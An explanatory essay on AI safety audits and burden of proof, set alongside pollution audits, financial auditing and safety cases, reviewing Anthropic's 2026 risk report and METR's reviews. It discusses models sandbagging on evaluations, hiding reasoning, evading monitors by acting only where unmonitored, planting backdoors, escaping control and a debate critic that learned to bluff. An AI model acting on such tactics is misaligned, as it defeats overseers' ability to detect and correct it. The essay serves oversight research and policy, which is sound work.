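Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and they too reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the change did not come merely from hiring more honest people. Six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

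The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts reinforce one another. Higher pay without back-checks could still leave room for bribes, and back-checks without randomly assigning auditors to plants would give auditors a reason to please the plants that might rehire them. Accuracy seems to have improved further when pay depended on it, but that evidence does not come from the experiment's randomized comparison.

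An AI developer that chooses and pays its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest, and a regulator or an industry fund could adopt all four reforms. However, repeating an audit of a model is harder than repeating a pollution reading, because two competent auditors may run different tests. The back-checkers in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, which made the readings easy to compare, but a fault common to both sets of instruments would have gone unnoticed. Two AI auditors from the same model family could likewise miss the same problems, even if neither had any reason to lie.

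## How developers and auditors divide the work in practice

The auditors in Gujarat took their own readings, but a financial auditor starts from what the company says about itself. By preparing the accounts, management makes several *assertions*, for example that the recorded sales took place and that the accounts leave nothing out. The auditor then gathers evidence about each assertion.

Auditors use different tests for different assertions. To check that recorded sales are real, an auditor picks entries from the sales ledger and looks for the matching delivery notes. To check that the ledger is complete, the auditor starts with delivery notes and looks for the matching entries, because checking entries can't reveal a sale the company never entered. Auditors also write to the company's bank and have it reply to them directly, so that management can't alter the answer.

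If the company withholds records, the auditor doesn't have to show that anything is wrong. The auditor can qualify the opinion or decline to give one, and a listed American company can't meet its reporting duties if its auditor gives no opinion on its accounts. The burden of production therefore stays with the company, even though the auditor does much of the searching.

Completeness is also the harder assertion for an AI developer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters against biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so the company's review records showed nothing unusual. In its previous risk report, in February, the company had not considered these conversations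 as a source of risk.

Anthropic then had a model scan everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, all but 62 of which came from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read the 62 and found no clear misuse. Anthropic still raised its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", and concluded that other gaps it didn't know about were now more likely.

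### Arguing that a system is safe

In a safety case, the company has to supply the facts and use them to argue that its system is safe. The operator of a British nuclear plant must prepare a safety case as a condition of its licence. In it, the operator identifies how the plant could release radiation, describes the safeguards against each accident and gives evidence that they work. The regulator examines the case and can withhold permission to operate.

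The maker of an airliner must similarly show that any system failure that would destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this from flight experience alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years, because *n* clean trials give an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate.

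Manufacturers instead calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, which they can measure. If two hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. About 300,000 hours of testing without a failure are enough to establish the rate for each system. But the calculation is only valid if nothing can disable both at once. AI developers can rarely argue this way, because they can't divide a model into parts with known failure rates, and a second model that monitors the first may fail in the same cases.

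A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for about thirty years. The manufacturer nominally met its burden of production with a safety case that left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and the independent adviser did not scrutinise the work properly.

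### Putting the burden on the developer

Akash Wasil argued in a 2023 post, *Reframing the burden of proof*, that AI companies should have to prove that their models are safe, rather than auditors having to prove that they are dangerous.

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues developed the idea in *Affirmative Safety* (2024). They propose that a regulator set limits for certain large risks and that developers of high-risk systems show that they stay below those limits. The evidence could cover a model's behavior, internal workings and training, as well as the company itself, such as its security and emergency plans.

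One objection to this rule is that, taken literally, it would ban the development of advanced AI, because nobody knows what would count as proof. Setting a risk limit above zero helps only partly, since the developer still needs a way to estimate the risk. The objection is weaker for less capable models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument, the simplest being that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. A developer can support that claim with tests, provided the model isn't deliberately underperforming on them. Once a model could cause a catastrophe, the developer has to argue that safeguards would stop it or that it can be trusted, and the evidence for those arguments is much weaker. The rule would then effectively ban some systems, which some of its supporters would consider the right result until better evidence exists.

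Regulators also face an evidence burden, since opponents of new rules often ask for proof of harm first. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. The companies that would be regulated control much of the evidence, and the tobacco industry used calls for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues therefore want early rules that produce evidence, for example by requiring developers to document their systems and report incidents. The objection to affirmative safety is that nobody knows how to prove a model safe. Companies can comply with these early rules without such proof, but the rules don't stop a dangerous model.

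### A safety case built on debate

*An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines what a safety case for a more capable system might need. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The company uses debate to train the agent to be honest, and has to support four claims.

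1. The agent has become good at the debate game. The company has to rule out that it held back during training and never tried its best arguments.
2. An agent that does well in the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent doesn't become much less honest once it is in use. Training continues during this period to keep it so.
4. The work it does can tolerate some errors.

The agent has to produce arguments that win debates, and the company has to show that winning is evidence of honesty. Support for that claim is still mixed. In experiments at Google DeepMind, debate made a model's solutions more accurate, but its critic learned to bluff and almost never conceded. Obfuscated arguments and systematic errors by the judge could also mean that winning isn't evidence of honesty.

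The fourth claim limits where the case applies. A few false results may be acceptable in research if other experiments would expose them, but even one fault in the refund change is unacceptable. Buhl and colleagues present the sketch as a list of problems to solve and don't claim that any existing system meets it. The sketch still lets an auditor see which claim a new experiment supports and which claims still lack evidence.

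### Anthropic's chain of claims

AI companies have begun to publish arguments about their actual models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of a model's misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. They called the document a risk report, not a safety case. It estimates the risk, while a safety case of the kind Wasil and colleagues want would show that the risk is below a limit set by someone else.

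Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August, is a much longer exercise. It covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased, somewhat more capable system called Model 2. One section is about models that might deliberately damage an organisation they work in. Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen, including sabotaging safety research, hiding backdoors in code and escaping the company's control. For each kind of misalignment, it breaks the risk into three factors:

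risk = (chance that it exists) × (harm it would do) × (share of that harm the safeguards would miss).

The company doesn't put numbers on these factors, but supports its ratings with numbered claims.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm it would do | Share missed by safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, and present in many situations | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
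| Unknown, and present only in particular situations | Low, combined with harm (Claim 4) | Included in the previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the eight routes are an adequate guide to the danger, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately planted misalignment is low.

Most of this depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without leaving evidence. Anthropic has seen no severe misalignment, which is good evidence that there is little of it if Claim 1 is true, but much weaker evidence if it is not. The commentator thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 is false.

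The evidence for Claim 1 comes from tests of four skills that a secretly misaligned model would need. The models did poorly at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to act. This is sensible evidence because a model without these skills would struggle to hide a plan. But a capable model could have deliberately underperformed on the tests. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

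As part of Claim 5, Anthropic argues that a model trying to do serious damage would probably have to make many attempts, that many of them would happen where the company monitors, and that the company would catch at least one. If each of 20 attempts had an independent 20% chance of being caught, there would be only about a 1% chance that all of them escaped detection. But if the model could tell which activity was unmonitored and acted only there, all 20 would escape detection.

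Thezvi is also sceptical because Anthropic already sees and tolerates a good deal of minor misbehaviour, so a dangerous attempt might not stand out. The company did not notice that its test models had internet access until it went back and searched, which makes it harder to believe that it would notice subtler problems.

Anthropic raised its overall rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, citing the incidents in cybersecurity tests, but said its arguments probably still supported "very low". Thezvi argues that the total can't be "very low" if the risk from planted misalignment is "low" under Claim 8, because the total can't be smaller than one of its parts.

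### Claude reviews the assessment

The report also contains Claude's review of the misalignment section. The Next Web reports that for this 24-minute review, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew.

Claude disclosed a conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section candid and largely faithful, but found part of it more reassuring than the full record supported. It also noted that a system for keeping certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly, letting in some of the company's tests. A model trained on a test may do well on it without behaving well elsewhere. Claude also objected that Anthropic had removed every detail of an incident that it considered among the most informative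 about the models' alignment.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but left out the incident. It said the first two criticisms would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

The praise deserves little weight, because a misaligned Mythos 5 would have reason to approve a report that called it safe. The criticisms deserve more, just as an agent's admission of failure is more credible than its claim of success. Some of them also disclose facts that a person with access could check, such as a disagreement among senior staff over whether to raise the risk rating. But outsiders can't check the missing incident, and the company decided what the reviewer could read.

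### What outside reviewers could see and publish

The evaluator METR reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments in 2026, and its conclusion about a claim often differed from its opinion of the evidence for that claim. In February, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), this claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and had all agreed, up to 17% of the staff could have thought otherwise. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

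METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It was persuaded by evidence from outside the company, namely its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field of research.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar verdict on the August misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the case for low risk will weaken as the models improve.

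METR's access and its freedom to publish varied from one review to the next.

| METR's review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026, misalignment | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part, but redacted nothing |
| November 2026, automated research | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

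The October reviewers made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic and report that none of their conclusions changed. But a veto can matter even if the company never uses it. A reader who sees only published reviews can't tell whether the company has blocked others, and a reviewer who expects a veto may soften a finding in advance. An auditor in Gujarat who hoped to be hired again had a similar incentive to be lenient.

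春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic had then changed the terms, giving six METR staff company computers, desks, and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors. Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

METR disputed more when it had more access. Anthropic had said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, which is the early-warning threshold in its policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed that threshold.

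Readers can check little of the reasoning behind this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they have to trust METR's judgment of the redacted evidence, much of which METR describes as open to more than one interpretation.

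Some reviews lose less information. For an earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and judged whether the removals were justified. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where noted in the report, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions. The conflict is probably sharpest when evidence of danger is also a trade secret, as with methods that speed up research.

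### Evidence before verification

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the greatest need is for much more concrete evidence about the risks from AI and how companies are managing them, and that verification is the wrong place to start. An auditor can test whether a sale took place, but AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. No company's public claims cover all the important questions, either.

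The wording of Anthropic's claims allows readers to reach very different risk estimates. One reader might take "very unlikely" in Claim 3 to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to be mitigated in Claim 6 to mean 80%, which gives a 0.2% chance of misalignment that the safeguards miss. Another might take them to mean 5% and 60%, which gives 2%. These estimates differ by a factor of ten, but no audit could show that either is wrong, because both readings fit the wording.

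Cotra wants companies to publish more of this evidence and outside investigators to produce some too. Instead of only checking a company's argument, the investigators would form hypotheses about the risks and look for ways to test them. They would then publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, which she calls *evidence transparency*. Publication would let other companies copy methods that work and let independent scientists join discussions about safety standards. Those scientists could also judge whether the investigators had done their job, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly investigator.

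Cotra writes in a personal capacity but works at METR, which does the kind of investigation she recommends. She acknowledges that her argument has a practical limit because investigators lack the time to publish everything and have to remove trade secrets. METR's November assessment, six weeks later, showed how restrictive that limit can be.

The proposal also affects who bears the burden of producing evidence. If outsiders gather it, a company may come to treat a lack of findings as a pass, which is the arrangement Wasil objected to. Outsiders also can't find what they don't know to ask for. The contractors' unfiltered conversations, for example, became known because Anthropic disclosed them.

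### What the law requires, and who pays the auditor

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), usually called SB 53, requires companies to produce safety evidence but doesn't require anyone to approve it. It applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are classed as large and have further duties.

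| Who | What they must produce | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | A safety framework, including how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside evaluators | The public |
| All frontier developers | A report on each new model, before or at its release | The public |
| Large developers | In that report, summaries of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part | The public |
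| Large developers | Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| All frontier developers | Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | The same office |

A large developer must also follow the framework it has published, and no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies may redact trade secrets, but they must describe the redactions where possible and keep the full text for five years. A large developer that breaks these rules risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

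SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk. A company that honestly reported a high risk could still release its model, unless its own framework ruled that out. The company must say how far outsiders took part in its assessments, but it doesn't have to involve any. The law is therefore closer to the evidence-producing rules that Casper and colleagues recommend than to affirmative safety. It creates a burden of production, and a company that fails to meet it faces a fine rather than a ban on its model.

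The White House accord of 29 September 2026 goes further on outside checks, but it is a commitment by the companies that signed it. As Desai (2026) describes it in *Schellman CEO*, developers are to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. Internal teams are to deal with any problems, and an independent board committee is to oversee the findings and the response.

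Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to make these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish the favourable result. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would benefit from rules requiring accredited assessors. But the gap still matters, because two companies could meet the same commitment with checks of very different quality.

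Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, since the company pays its auditor. After the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act (2002) required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor. It also barred auditors from keeping the books they audit and created a public board to inspect audit firms. Neither SB 53 nor the accord, as Desai describes it, contains comparable rules for AI evaluators.

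The developer usually chooses the evaluator and decides what it can see. Payment is less of a problem with METR, a non-profit that has said it takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access to their models and still needs their cooperation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can now demand an outside review of a risk report, but it did not do so for the August report.

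Assigning evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, would require several who are qualified, and each would need time inside a company to learn how its systems work. Rotating them often would keep them independent but waste much of what they had learned.
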